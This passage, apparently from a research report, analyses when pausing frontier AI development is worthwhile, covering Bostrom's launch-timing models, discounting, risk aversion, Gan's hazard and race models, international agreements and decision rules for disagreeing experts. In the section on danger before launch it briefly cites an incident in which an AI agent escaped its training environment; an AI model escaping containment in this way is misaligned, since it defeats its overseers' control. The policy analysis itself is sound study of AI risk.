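These thresholds count a year of life in the distant future the same as a year now. With a discount rate ρ, the threshold for any wait becomes (m₀ − m₁)/(m₀ + ρ + r). At 3 percent a year, a life with Bostrom's post-launch death rate is worth about 33 present years, and a life with today's death rate is worth 18. Superintelligence then makes life less than twice as valuable, instead of 35 times as valuable, and the highest risk at which launching now is better than never launching falls from 97 to 44 percent. The threshold for waiting changes much less, from 19 to 15 percent if safety work removes a tenth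 of the risk a year. People who discount the future have less to gain from launching, but delay also matters less to them.

Bostrom then supposes that superintelligence makes life better as well as longer. Without discounting this barely changes anything, because 1,400 ordinary years were already worth so much more than 40. With discounting it changes a lot, as these thresholds for any wait show (safety progress is again 10 percent a year):

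| Life after launch | No discounting | 3% discount rate |
|---|---|---|
| As good as today | 19% | 15% |
| Twice as good | 19% | 25% |
| Ten times as good | 19% | 32% |

If life after launch is only longer, impatience weakens the case for hurrying, because most of the benefit lies in the distant future. But if life is also much better, the benefit starts on the first day, so impatience strengthens that case. However good that life is, the threshold can't rise above (m₀ + ρ)/(m₀ + ρ + r), which is 34 percent here, because a better life increases both the loss if people die waiting and the loss if the launch fails.

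Most people also don't think that a life of 1,400 years would be 35 times as good as one of 40. Bostrom expects few people to accept a coin flip that would either double their remaining years or kill them at once. He therefore adds risk aversion over years of life and sets gamma at 0.26, within a range of 0.15 to 0.35 taken from health economics research. Gamma in Jones's models applies to consumption, so the two values are not comparable.

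With life twice as good and a 3 percent discount rate, risk aversion lengthens the best wait at a starting risk of 50 percent from 6.7 to 8.4 years. At 20 percent it turns an immediate launch into a wait of 1.1 years. The risk that people finally accept drops from 25 to about 21 percent. (In a few cases where safety work achieves almost nothing, the best wait is three or four days. That is a quirk of the formula, in which the first few days of remaining life are extremely valuable.)

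These effects are modest because the gamma is low. Someone with a gamma of 0.26 would refuse to bet their remaining years on a coin flip if heads doubled them, but would accept if heads multiplied them by 2.6. A person with 40 years left would bet them all for an even chance of 104. Many people would surely refuse that bet too. Someone who would accept only if heads multiplied their years by ten would have a gamma of about 0.7, and their cutoff between now and never, without discounting, would be 66 percent instead of 97. The research Bostrom relies on can't have observed real choices about lives of 1,400 years, so the higher gamma is hard to rule out.

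### Why the best pause may come late

Safety work will probably progress faster at some stages than at others. Bostrom's multiphase model separates the time before artificial general intelligence (AGI) exists from a deliberate pause between building it and deploying it widely. Before AGI exists, safety researchers can study only its weaker predecessors. Once it is built, they can examine the system itself, run it under controlled conditions and use its abilities in their own work. Bostrom expects this to bring a burst of progress, which he calls a "safety windfall", followed by diminishing returns as researchers run out of easier problems.

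In his first example, AGI is available today, and the pause passes through four stages. The thresholds in the table come from his formula, assuming a 3 percent discount rate, life twice as good after launch, and no risk aversion.

| Stage of the pause | Risk falls each year by | Share of the original risk left at the end | Threshold for continuing |
|---|---|---|---|
| First 3.6 months | 70% | 70% | 3% |
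| Next year | 25% | 52% | 12% |
| Next five years | 5% | 40% | 37% |
| Afterwards | 2% | Falls slowly | 53% |

Waiting is worthwhile as long as the current risk is above the threshold for the current stage. If the risk starts at 50 percent, it falls to 35 percent after 3.6 months and to 26 percent a year later. That is too low to justify entering the slow third stage, so the best time to launch is after 1.3 years. Bostrom's own results, which include risk aversion, also give a pause of 1.3 years for starting risks of 20 and 50 percent. The pause is 3.6 months for a starting risk of 5 percent and 6.3 years for 80 percent or more. The best pause often has exactly one of these three lengths because he assumes that progress slows sharply at those points, so the precise lengths carry little information.

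Bostrom also considers the case where people can make AGI arrive sooner. His strategy, "swift to harbor, slow to berth", is to build AGI quickly and then pause before launching it. Suppose AGI is five years away, the risk of launching today would be 20 percent, and safety work removes a tenth of that risk each year until AGI arrives. If people can't change the arrival date, they should pause for 3.6 months when AGI arrives. If they can, they should build it immediately and pause for 1.3 years, which is still 3.7 years sooner than launching in five years without a pause.

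This argument supports pausing deployment but partly counts against pausing frontier training, because delaying the training of more capable models would prolong the period in which Bostrom expects slower safety progress. However, in his calculation people can shorten the time before AGI but not lengthen it, so it does not directly test a training pause.

It also assumes that all the danger from AI comes at launch, so an unreleased system is harmless however long researchers study it. Gan separates the danger of having a capable model, which adds up each month, from the danger of training a stronger one. Pausing training removes the second danger while the pause lasts, but existing models remain dangerous. OpenAI's September incident, in which an agent escaped its training environment, is a reason to take danger before launch seriously.

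Suppose that keeping AGI in the laboratory carried a 1 percent chance of catastrophe each month, the cap that the AI Futures Project uses as an example. With the table's other settings unchanged, the threshold for continuing the pause through the first 3.6 months would rise from 3 to 12 percent, and the threshold for the following year would rise from 12 to 35 percent. A short pause could still be worthwhile, but rushing to build the system to study it would look much less attractive. Stopping earlier, with a weaker and safer model, might be better even if researchers learned less from it.

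### Timing when survival or income is what counts

Damon Binder published a simpler timing model in 2021, which Bostrom cites. It measures only whether humanity survives, not how long individuals live. In the model, people face a yearly chance μ of extinction from other causes, and superintelligence ends that danger if it goes well. They should wait as long as the yearly percentage growth in the chance of a successful launch exceeds μ. If AI risk falls at rate r, they should launch once it reaches μ/(μ + r).

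This is Bostrom's threshold with m₁ set to zero and deaths replaced by extinction. With μ at 2.5 percent, both models give a threshold of about 19 percent. But the yearly chance that something other than AI kills everyone is surely far lower than the chance that a given person dies. If it is 0.1 percent, and safety work removes a tenth of AI risk each year, the threshold is 0.9 percent. A planner who starts at 20 percent risk should then wait 29 years, compared with eight months in Bostrom's model. Most of that gap comes from the ethical dispute over whether only existing people count.

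The two thresholds also create a problem for safety researchers, because partial progress on safety could bring the launch forward. If they reduce the risk from 30 to 15 percent, launching becomes attractive to people who care about their own lives and use Bostrom's figures, but a planner concerned with humanity's survival would still want to wait for decades.

The next table adds delay to Jones's one-off gamble in the same way, using his example with a gamma of 2 and 10 percent growth. It assumes that ordinary growth of 2 percent continues during the wait and that AI risk falls by a tenth each year. Each figure is the risk above which the alternative is better than launching now.

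| Model | Never launching | Launching in five years | Launching in one year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jones, AI brings only wealth | 4.9% | 1.9% | 1.6% |
| Jones, AI also halves mortality | 29% | 6.6% | 5.5% |
| Bostrom, 3% discount rate | 44% | 19% | 16% |
| Bostrom, no discounting | 97% | 24% | 20% |

The possibility of delay lowers every threshold by more than half, and lowers the highest ones most. The 29 percent that Jones's planner would accept for halved mortality looks reckless beside the survey estimates of catastrophe. Yet the same planner should put off the launch for a year at any risk above 5.5 percent. (The 0.28 percent in *The Economics of p(doom)* is already lower than every figure in the table, even with "never" as the only alternative.)

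Houlden's forum post, *'The AI Dilemma'*, studies pauses in Jones's other model, where AI carries a yearly hazard for as long as it runs. Houlden first considers a six-month pause that reduces the yearly hazard from 1 percent to 0.95 or 0.9 percent, with 30 percent growth while AI is running. The pause makes people better off only if gamma is low and either the discount rate is low or the pause reduces the hazard to 0.9 percent. It raises the discounted value of the future by 3.27 percent in the best case, and lowers it by around 0.4 percent when it makes people worse off.

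A pause helps most when gamma is low. Low-gamma planners take the most risk, but they also run AI the longest, so they benefit most from a lower yearly hazard. A planner with a high gamma wants only a few years of fast growth, or none, and so gains little from a safer system.

Houlden then let the planner choose the length of the pause. In the original results, pausing was worthwhile only if the hazard fell quickly and either gamma or the discount rate was low. A five-year pause, for example, would cut the yearly hazard from 1 to 0.6 percent, and a 13-year pause would cut it to 0.27 percent. In August 2025, Houlden added a correction. The code had searched for a local optimum instead of a global one, so it could return no pause as the best choice when a slightly longer pause was worse but a much longer one was better. The corrected code finds worthwhile pauses that the original missed. Houlden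 left the old table in the post, but it is not reliable evidence that economic models rarely favour pausing.

### How much depends on safety progress

The rate of safety progress affects the threshold more than anything else in these models, and nobody has measured it. Gan sees Amodei's view that extra time is more useful for safety now than in 2023 as a reason for optimism, but not as a number that a regulator can use. In Gan's own scenario, fitted to the AI Futures Project's judgments, safety research halves the hazard every 2.9 months if it gets all of a laboratory's compute. The hazard would then fall by about 94 percent a year, compared with the 10 percent that Bostrom calls moderate. In Bostrom's formula, that rate would put the threshold for a short wait below 1 percent.

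The work laboratories do during a pause therefore matters as much as its length. If companies had to spend all their compute on serving customers, as in the AI Futures Project's simplest proposal, and safety work stopped completely, the threshold would be 97 percent. If the freed compute went to safety research and Gan's scenario were right, the threshold would be under 1 percent. A person could consistently support one of these pauses and oppose the other without changing their view of the danger.

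Research may not reduce some of the risk, such as the chance that a government deliberately uses a well-understood system to seize power. Assuming steady progress also leaves this out, because it implies that enough time can remove nearly all the risk. If safety work removes a tenth of the remaining technical risk each year, but half of today's total risk is the kind research can't reduce, the threshold for waiting at all rises from 19 to 31 percent.

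Uncertainty about the rate makes less difference to short waits. Someone who thinks 1 percent and 20 percent a year equally likely has a threshold of 17 percent for a very short wait, almost the same as someone sure of 11 percent a year. For a five-year pause, the uncertain person needs a risk of 26 percent and the other person needs 22. If progress turns out to be fast, most of the gain comes early, and if it turns out to be slow, the later years achieve little. (Safety tests during the pause could show which is true.)

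### How much depends on longer lives

The threshold for waiting is not very sensitive to what seems the shakiest assumption, a life expectancy of 1,400 years after launch. If safety work removes a tenth of the risk each year, the threshold is 19 percent for a life expectancy of 1,400 years, 15 percent for 200 years and 12 percent for 100. It falls sharply only when the gain in life expectancy is small. If launch raises life expectancy from 40 years to 60, the threshold is 6 percent, and someone who starts at a risk of 20 percent should wait 11 years, compared with eight months if life expectancy is 1,400 years.

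Doubts about whether superintelligence would cure ageing have little effect on the threshold for the same reason. If there is only a one-in-ten chance of 1,400-year lives, and people otherwise live for 60 years, the average is 194 years and the threshold is still about 15 percent. People who find this unconvincing probably object to the averaging, which lets a small chance of a very long life outweigh a large chance of a 60-year one. Assuming stronger risk aversion over years of life would express that objection better than lowering the estimate of what medicine could achieve.

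The best length of pause also depends on the death rate before launch. Bostrom points out that if medicine without superintelligence were about to reduce age-related decline by 90 percent, fewer people would die during a 50-year wait than during a ten-year wait today. He also runs the multiphase model with the death rate falling to 1 in 1,400 once AGI exists but before anyone deploys it. At a starting risk of 50 percent, with AGI available today, the best pause rises from 1.3 to 6.3 years, or to about 15 years if people also discount the future at 1.5 percent instead of 3. If the death rate doubles instead, perhaps because weaker AI spreads biological weapons, the best pause at a starting risk of 20 percent falls from 1.3 years to less than seven months. Bostrom thinks a sudden rise in deaths is more likely than a sudden fall, because clinical trials would slow new treatments but not attacks.

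## Could a pause raise the risk instead of lowering it?

The thresholds so far assume that waiting makes AI safer or leaves the risk unchanged. Some opponents of a pause think it would make catastrophe more likely. Even Bostrom, in whose models a short pause is often best, warns that a badly implemented one could do more harm than good.

### Danger from waiting and danger from advancing

Gan uses "state hazard" for the danger that adds up each month from having a capable model, and "step hazard" for the danger of training a stronger one.

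Suppose it takes 18 months to get from today's models to superhuman ones, state hazard is 0.01 a month, and the advances carry a total step hazard of 0.20. The total hazard is 18 × 0.01 + 0.20 = 0.38, so the probability of catastrophe is 1 − e^(−0.38), or 32 percent. At half speed, the same progress takes 36 months. State hazard doubles to 0.36, but step hazard stays at 0.20 because developers make the same advances, and the probability of catastrophe rises to 43 percent.

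Safety research can reverse this result if it progresses fast enough. In the table, this research lowers both hazards at a steady rate throughout the climb.

| Safety research halves the danger | Catastrophe probability at full speed | At half speed |
|---|---|---|
| Never | 32% | 43% |
| Every 12 months | 21% | 21% |
| Every 6 months | 15% | 12% |

In this example, the harm and benefit of slowing down are equal if research halves the danger every year. If research progresses more slowly, the harm from the extra months of exposure outweighs the benefit of the extra knowledge.

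During a full pause, the only danger is state hazard, which is low while models are weak, so an early pause adds little risk. Gan models an 18-month climb in capabilities with a 75 percent chance of catastrophe at full speed, assuming that safety research achieves nothing. Even then, a 12-month pause at the start lowers the probability by 4.7 percentage points, because companies accumulate chips while they wait and then pass through the more dangerous levels faster. The same pause raises the risk if it starts after month 12.8. Compute floors that delay the climb by a year raise the risk by 5.4 points. Requiring companies to use older models for research raises it by 16.8 points, because this adds the most time near the end, when state hazard is highest.

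### Growth as a source of safety

In *Existential Risk and Growth*, Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024) make a broader argument against slowing down. The world already has dangerous technology, such as nuclear weapons and the means to engineer pathogens. If progress stopped and the chance of catastrophe stayed at 0.1 percent a year, humanity would have about a 90 percent chance of surviving a century but only about a 37 percent chance of surviving a thousand years. Eventually a catastrophe would be certain. A long future is possible only if later technology makes the world safer, and in that case faster growth helps because people spend less time at each dangerous level of technology.

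Later technology might be safer because it includes better protection, such as vaccines, or because richer people are willing to pay more for safety. Trammell and Aschenbrenner model the second effect with a planner who can give up some consumption to reduce danger. The yearly hazard is proportional to A^α × x^β, where A is the level of technology and x is the share of potential consumption that people keep. At first people are poor, so they keep everything and the hazard rises with technology. As they get richer, extra consumption matters less to them and survival matters more, so they spend more on safety and the hazard falls. Trammell and Aschenbrenner call this rise and fall an existential risk Kuznets curve.

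The result holds only if β is larger than α, so that a richer society can reduce the hazard without consuming less than before. γ must also be above 1. If it is lower, the hazard never falls fast enough, and catastrophe is certain in the long run even under the best policy.

In their worked example, gamma is 1.5, technology grows by 2 percent a year, and today's hazard is 0.1 percent a year. These values give humanity about a 65 percent chance of long-term survival, and jumping ten years ahead in technology would raise that chance by 0.7 percentage points. By the same arithmetic, stopping all technological progress for a year would lower it by less than 0.07 points. A pause that reduced AI risk by 0.1 points would more than offset that loss.

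In a revision of the paper, Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025) conclude that the growth rate that minimises risk is typically positive and may easily be high. Below that rate, faster growth brings more consumption and less danger. A simpler model shows why such a rate can exist. Let v be the speed of progress, with today's speed equal to 1. Each advance exposes people to state hazard of h/v, because slower progress takes longer. If rushing makes advances more dangerous, the step hazard of each might be kv. The total hazard is smallest when v equals the square root of h/k. If the two hazards are equal today, the present speed is the safest. If step hazard is four times as large as state hazard today, half the present speed is the safest, and slowing down further would raise the risk.

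It is much less clear that this argument counts against a pause on frontier training, because it concerns speeding up or slowing down all technology together. A training pause would hold back one technology while research on vaccines and pandemic detection continued. If all the danger came from taking new technological steps, and each step were equally risky at any speed, going faster would not change the total risk, but stopping permanently would avoid the risk from the remaining steps.

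Trammell and Aschenbrenner also give an example in which protection improves with time while danger grows with technology, so speeding up the technology can reduce a positive chance of survival to zero. Bostrom's timing model similarly assumes that AI becomes safer with each year of work, whenever people launch it. So a person's view of a pause depends partly on whether they expect protection against AI to come mainly from time or from more advanced AI. Bostrom's "safety windfall" after AGI arrives combines both sources.

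The forum discussion *Leopold Aschenbrenner returns to X-risk and growth* includes the objection that the argument may fail if the peak of AI risk is very high. People concerned about that peak mostly try to lower it by spending more on safety rather than slowing growth. On this view, a pause makes sense if people use the time to lower the peak before they reach it.

### Unused chips and better algorithms

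Chip factories would keep running during a pause on training. If compute doubles every six months, as Gan assumes, laboratories would have four times as much after a year. When they resumed, they could advance much faster than before. In Gan's scenario, a 12-month pause at the start delays the end of the climb in AI capability by only 5.2 months. The AI Futures Project worries that such an "overhang" of compute could cause a very fast takeoff when an international agreement ends.

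There is no good evidence on how dangerous rapid catch-up after a pause would be. In Gan's model, catching up quickly is an advantage because it shortens exposure to dangerous AI models. But that result depends on the assumption that ten advances in one month are no riskier than ten in a year. If developers learn from each AI model before they train the next, or governments need time to notice trouble, a sudden burst of progress could be much more dangerous than the same progress spread over a longer period.

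Supporters of a pause can reply that the restart needs rules too. If a laboratory's compute has quadrupled, it can follow its original development path one year late by using an eighth of its compute instead of half. A regulator could therefore prevent the jump by limiting the share of compute that goes to capability research after the pause. Governments could also limit the number of chips. Algorithms are harder to control, since researchers can improve them with small experiments and inspectors can't count ideas the way they count chips. This is one reason the treaty Yudkowsky and Soares want would restrict research as well as training.

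### Rivals and secret projects

A country that pauses alone may lose its lead to a less careful one. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026) cites an estimate by the research group Epoch AI that Chinese models have lagged the American frontier by seven months on average since 2023. On that estimate, the United States might lose its lead if it paused alone for more than seven months.

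In *Agreements Have a Clock*, Gan (2026) argues that the leader has more time than this because the follower learns from the leader. In the main scenario, the follower is six months behind and gets 81 percent of its initial progress from ideas that spread from the leader's work. When the leader stops, these ideas gradually run out, and the follower takes 12 months to catch up. The 12-month figure is a judgment by the AI Futures Project, and Gan derives the 81 percent partly from it. If the follower does more of its own research than the model assumes, the leader has less time.

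*Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that racing makes opponents more likely to race, so refusing to pause is not a safe default. Aschenbrenner is more doubtful about cooperation, and in 2024 he called hopes for an international safety treaty "fanciful", according to *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner’s Dilemma*.

In a prisoner's dilemma, each side does better by racing whatever the other does. Gan's payoffs have this form, but only because a country that races alone faces a fairly low risk. If the chance of catastrophe is 20 percent, getting ahead in secret is worth 3.2 to that country, and pausing together is worth 2.5. If the chance is above 34 percent, pausing together is worth more, so each country would want to pause if it were confident that the other would. Whether the race is a prisoner's dilemma therefore depends partly on how dangerous the racers think AI is.

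Even so, countries would want to check that others were complying. Inspectors could count chips, audit data centres and allow training only in approved places. In Gan's model, inspectors don't need to catch every violation. A 32 percent chance of discovery in time is enough to make cheating not worthwhile, since a country that is caught only gets the race it would have had anyway. But a country that cheated regardless would succeed 68 percent of the time, so this level of detection deters cheating only if governments weigh their options roughly as they do in the model.

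Agreements also get harder to enforce as compute grows, because a country that cheats could catch up faster. The follower's catch-up time falls from 12 months at the start of a pause to 8.6 months after one year and 5.7 months after two. With Gan's illustrative payoffs, both countries have reason to keep the agreement for 18.9 months. It can last 25.5 months if both also commit to the same verified safety research, and 31.8 months if monitoring costs half as much. No agreement is possible if monitoring costs twice as much. Gan stresses that the payoffs are not based on evidence, so the direction of these changes is more informative than the exact number of months.

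Limits on chips would address the cause of this problem, since the catch-up time shrinks only because compute keeps growing. Freezing both sides' compute at current levels would preserve the leader's advantage, while limiting both to the same total would help the follower. In Gan's model, a follower with as much compute as the leader could catch up in 4.4 months. A leader that wants time to respond to cheating would prefer the freeze, but the follower might call it unfair and refuse to sign.

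*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) also finds that verification slows the race during development but destabilizes the final stage, when one side may be close enough to AGI to break out. Inspections may therefore offer the least protection at the most dangerous stage.

Military exemptions could cause similar trouble even if nobody cheated. The European Union's AI Act, for example, does not apply to systems used only for military, defence or national security purposes. A pause with such an exemption would stop the companies, which outsiders can partly observe, while governments could continue in secret. Governments could perhaps also hire the engineers and rent the chips that the companies no longer needed. Rival governments would notice and might do the same.

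Supporters can answer that the United States and the Soviet Union accepted limits and inspections even on nuclear weapons. A limit on chips could also cover every large data centre, whatever its purpose. But the 1972 treaty against biological weapons had no inspections, and the Soviet Union secretly expanded its programme after signing it. Governments may also resist inspections to protect military secrets. Gan's figures for monitoring costs leave this out, so they are probably too low for military projects. Supporters' replies seem weaker here than on the overhang, where a regulator could at least restrict the restart of training.

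### Pausing too early or for too long

If a country with a year's lead uses it to pause early, it can't use that time again later. In Gan's scenario, three quarters of the danger at full speed falls in the last three months of the rise in AI capability. A leader that pauses early might have no lead left for those months, and safety researchers would have spent the year studying weaker models. Amodei made a similar objection to the 2023 proposal.

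The reply is that safety knowledge gained early protects every later model. In Gan's model, the earliest pause is the most effective if researchers learn equally fast at every capability level and their findings still apply to stronger models. A later pause is better if much of the early knowledge becomes obsolete. People who think today's safety methods will work on superhuman AI should therefore want to pause sooner than people who expect to need new ones.

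*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that choose at every date how fast to develop AI, while the safe level of capability rises steadily. Equally advanced firms can sustain a pause unless their capabilities are too far above the safe level, in which case they race. If this is right, a government that delays a voluntary pause until AI is plainly dangerous may find that the companies can no longer cooperate.

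A pause could also outlast its purpose, since governments rarely want responsibility for restarting something dangerous. People would remain exposed to other dangers that AI might have reduced. If the chance of a catastrophe from other causes is 0.1 percent a year, it is about 2 percent over 20 years and 9.5 percent over a century. Someone concerned only with survival should therefore accept a 20-year halt if it reduces AI risk by more than about 2 percentage points, but should want a much larger reduction for a century-long halt. A pause that expires by default guards against an endless halt, but it may expire before AI is safe.

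### Races between companies

Competition between companies is one reason a government might impose a pause, but it can also make partial measures backfire. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms that divide limited resources between speed and safety. In the model, when the same total resources are spread over more firms, the industry spends more on speed, and AGI is more likely to end in disaster if it arrives.

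When the number of firms exceeds a critical level, they keep racing even though reaching AGI has a negative expected value for them. In the University of Chicago's *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety*, Dziuda explains that a catastrophe would harm a firm whether or not it took part, so it may as well try to win. This could explain why company leaders ask for regulation while spending billions on the technology, since a rule that binds everyone lets each firm slow down without falling behind.

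In the model, limits on compute can also be counterproductive. Extra resources always bring AGI sooner. They also make it safer when there are few firms, because firms can spend more on both speed and safety, but more dangerous when there are many. A compute limit could therefore raise the risk in an industry with only a few leading developers. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that fewer firms, credible commitments to caution, and a careful public project can each help in some circumstances. The public project would give private firms a reason to be more cautious.

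The finding applies to a cap that leaves companies free to cut safety first. A strict pause would avoid this problem because it forbids speed altogether, and the firms in their model spend only on speed or safety. Combining the cap with a required amount of safety research would help, but Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, shows that companies could undo part of the gain. When a rule raises the share of compute that three competing companies spend on safety from 5 to 25 percent, they raise the share for capability research from 50 to 75 percent, and the probability of catastrophe falls only from 75 to 54 percent. Customers bring in no revenue in this model, so companies are too willing to stop serving them. Gan expects September's White House accord to leave the race as fast as before because it audits safety but doesn't limit speed.

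The two models differ on what happens if a single company slows down. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues expect its competitors to slow down too if its commitment is convincing. In Gan's model, the competitors might speed up. With three companies, the other two slow down after a small slowdown only if the prize for winning is more than three times what each company keeps anyway. They do slow down after a large one, but only part of the way.

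### Who imposes the pause

A common rule for all three companies works far better than restraint by one. In Gan's model, the rule that maximizes their joint profits would stretch the climb from 18 months to 69 and cut the probability of catastrophe from 75 to 6 percent. But 69 months is much longer than any one country could wait if a rival kept going. The next table comes from *Agreements Have a Clock*, whose model includes a rival country.

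| Who pauses, and for how long | Global catastrophe probability |
|---|---|
| Nobody | 80% |
| The leading country, 12 months | 29% |
| Both countries, 12 months | 27% |
| Both countries, 24 months | 7% |

For the first year, a national pause is almost as good as an international one, because the follower is still behind and most of the danger from its AI is yet to come. A leader that uses its lead to work on safety can therefore get most of the benefit of a one-year treaty without negotiating one. After the first year, the follower overtakes the leader. Gan assumes that the follower's safety research is half as productive as the leader's, so an open-ended national moratorium would probably be the most likely kind of pause to backfire, unless it led other countries to join.

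National rules that slow AI development without stopping it can also raise the global risk. In Gan's scenario, the monthly risk cap and the rule about older research models both do this when the follower races, even though they make the leader's own AI safer. They cause most of their delay late in AI development, when the follower can catch up with the leader at a dangerous level of capability. Compute floors spread the delay more evenly.

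An international ban could last much longer, but its benefit depends on verification and on what happens when it ends. The 7 percent figure in the table applies if the danger ends everywhere once one country completes development safely, perhaps because its AI can defend against the other country's. If the country that is behind still has to complete its own development, with its weaker safety research, the figure is 79 percent. A treaty that pauses training without sharing safety research might therefore achieve very little.

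### When no level of risk justifies the pause

Under the formula in the first section, a pause that leaves the risk unchanged has a threshold of 100 percent. If a pause raises the risk, there is no threshold, because launching now is better at every level of risk.

A pause that raises the risk looks worse to people who think AI is more dangerous. Suppose a good future is worth 100 points, and a pause reduces that value by 5 percent and multiplies the risk by 1.1. An expert who puts today's risk at 2 percent would expect to lose 5.1 points by pausing, while one who puts it at 50 percent would expect to lose about 7.3. Neither would favour this pause on safety grounds, though they might want it for another reason, such as giving governments time to decide how to share the gains.

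Many people will be unsure whether a pause would help. If they see a 70 percent chance that it halves the risk and a 30 percent chance that it raises the risk by half, they expect 80 percent of the risk to remain. If the pause also reduces the good future's value by 5 percent, it is justified only when the risk is above about 21 percent, compared with 9.5 percent if they were sure that the pause would halve the risk. If they thought the two effects equally likely, no risk short of certain catastrophe would justify the pause.

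Each of these judgments applies to a specific pause. An expert could expect a two-year national moratorium to raise the risk but a verified two-year agreement with shared safety research to halve it. That expert would oppose the moratorium at any level of risk. If the agreement also reduced the good future's value by 5 percent, they would support it when the risk without it was above 9.5 percent.

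## Under what conditions is a pause best for every expert?

Experts can disagree about the size of a danger and still agree on what to do. Suppose a pause is best when the risk of launching now is above 9.5 percent. Three experts who put that risk at 30, 50 and 80 percent would all support a pause. They would no longer agree if one of them put the risk at 5 percent or thought the pause would backfire. Decision theorists have three standards for sorting the options in such cases.

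### Robustly best, E-admissible and maximal

An option is robustly best if it has the highest expected value under every distribution in the credal set. People usually mean this when they hope a policy is right "whoever turns out to be correct".

An option is E-admissible if it has the highest expected value under at least one of the probability distributions being considered. *Decision-making with E-admissibility given a finite assessment of choices* (2022) credits this standard to the philosopher Isaac Levi. If each expert has one distribution, the E-admissible options are those that at least one expert ranks first.

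An option is maximal if no single alternative beats it under every distribution. The term means "not ruled out", although it sounds like "best". Several options can be maximal at once, and a maximal option can be nobody's favourite. If a pause is maximal, the panel can't unanimously name a better option, but the same may be true of launching now.

Every robustly best option is E-admissible, and every E-admissible option is maximal. The second claim holds because if an option is best under some distribution, no alternative can beat it under every distribution. *Decision-Making with Belief Functions* (2018), a review of such rules, also notes that the E-admissible options are a subset of the maximal ones.

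An option can be maximal without being E-admissible. Troffaes (2018), in *Decision making under uncertainty using imprecise probabilities*, gives an example with a coin whose chance of heads is between 28 and 70 percent. The bets on offer include one that pays 4 on heads, one that pays 4 on tails, one that pays 3 on heads and 2 on tails, and a safe bet that pays 2.35 either way. No single bet has a higher expected payoff than the safe bet over the whole range, so the safe bet is maximal. But for each chance of heads in the range, some other bet has a higher expected payoff, so the safe bet is not E-admissible.

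Troffaes suggests perhaps we should not count the safe bet as optimal. Someone who picked the tails bet with 20 percent probability and the 3-and-2 bet with 80 percent probability would expect 2.40 whichever way the coin landed.

Applying these definitions to AI raises a technical problem because Troffaes assumes that the uncertain facts don't depend on the decision, while the chance of catastrophe does depend on whether people pause. The four outcomes used earlier to build the credal set avoid this problem. For example, "catastrophe only if launched now" is either true or false whatever people choose.

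### The proof for two options

Suppose the only options are launching now and one particular pause. Every expert agrees that the pause costs a fraction c of the good future's value and multiplies the risk by k. An expert who puts the risk of launching now at p then expects the pause to gain

p × (1 − k(1 − c)) − c,

as a fraction of the good future's value. If k(1 − c) is less than 1, this is a straight line that rises with p and crosses zero at the risk threshold, p*. So every expert above p* prefers the pause, and every expert below it prefers launching. That leaves three cases (ignoring exact ties).

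- If the lower probability of catastrophe is above p*, every expert is above it. The pause is robustly best, and launching now is not even maximal.
- If the upper probability is below p*, every expert is below it, and launching now is robustly best.
- If p* lies between them, the least worried expert prefers launching and the most worried prefers the pause. Neither option beats the other for everyone, so both are maximal, and each is somebody's favourite, so both are E-admissible.

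With only two options, the "maximal" options are the same as the "E-admissible" ones, so confusion over the terms does little harm. The invented experts' estimates of 2, 12 and 50 percent fall on both sides of the 9.5 percent threshold, so both options are permissible. Without the expert at 2 percent, the range would be 12 to 50 percent, and only the pause would be permissible.

When both options are permissible, they are incomparable rather than tied. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that a small improvement to one option breaks a tie but need not settle a choice between incomparable options. If an optimist thinks a pause would make things 4 points worse and a pessimist thinks it would make them 21 points better, improving the pause by one point will not end their disagreement. The pause would have to improve by at least 4 points to win over the optimist.

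### Three launch dates and two experts

With three options, the standards lead to different choices. The next table gives expected years of remaining life under two experts' estimates, both of which have the risk falling by 10 percent a year. The numbers, which Bostrom doesn't publish, were calculated for this report from his timing formula and death rates, with no discounting.

| Risk if launched now | Launch now | Wait 5 years | Wait 11 years |
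|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 1,330 | 1,204 | 1,056 |
| 60% | 560 | 802 | 873 |

For example, the expert who starts at 60 percent risk expects to live 4.7 years during the five-year wait and has an 88 percent chance of being alive at the end of it. By then the risk has fallen to 35 percent, and a successful launch brings 1,400 more years. The expert's total life expectancy is therefore 4.7 + 0.88 × 0.65 × 1,400, or about 802 years using unrounded inputs. If any length of wait were possible, this expert would choose eleven years.

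The expert who puts the risk at 5 percent wants to launch now and the expert who puts it at 60 percent wants to wait 11 years, so no option is robustly best. Both options are E-admissible because each is one expert's first choice. The five-year wait is not E-admissible, since neither expert ranks it first. It is still maximal, because launching now doesn't beat it for the more worried expert and waiting 11 years doesn't beat it for the other.

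The five-year wait becomes E-admissible if the credal set includes every probability between 5 and 60 percent. It beats launching now above about 24 percent and beats the 11-year wait below about 42 percent, so it is the best of the three between those figures. At 30 percent, it gives 1,021 years, against 980 for launching now and 973 for waiting 11 years. A mixture of the two experts' views falls in this range if the worried expert gets between 34 and 68 percent of the weight.

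Mixtures like these belong in the set only if they are themselves credible opinions. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* finds two polarised camps among AI experts, according to the summary in *The Economics of p(doom)*. One camp sees AI as a controllable tool and gives low probabilities of doom, while the other sees it as an uncontrollable agent and gives high ones. A government unsure which camp to believe could sensibly put the risk at 30 percent. A five-year wait would then be a reasonable choice, even though neither camp recommends it.

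Some compromises are not best at any probability of catastrophe, even one between the experts' estimates. Suppose a government runs the five-year pause badly, so that the risk falls by only 5 percent a year while it lasts. The expert who puts the probability of catastrophe at 5 percent now expects 1,192 years from the pause, and the expert who puts it at 60 percent expects 667. The pause is still maximal when compared with launching now and a well-run 11-year wait, because neither alternative is better on both experts' views. Yet at every probability of catastrophe, one of the two is better than the pause. As with the safe bet on the coin, both experts would also expect more from a lottery. A 60 percent chance of launching now and a 40 percent chance of waiting 11 years would give them 1,221 and 685 years. Nobody should decide the fate of the world by lottery, but the comparison shows that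 being maximal is a low standard, and a supporter who shows only that a weak pause meets it has not defended the pause well.

### When the pause can have any length

Governments can choose from more than three dates. In Bostrom's basic model, each expert has one favourite launch date, and other dates get worse the further they are from it on either side. The maximal launch dates are therefore exactly those from the earliest favourite to the latest. For the experts at 5 and 60 percent, that means any date from today to 11 years from now.

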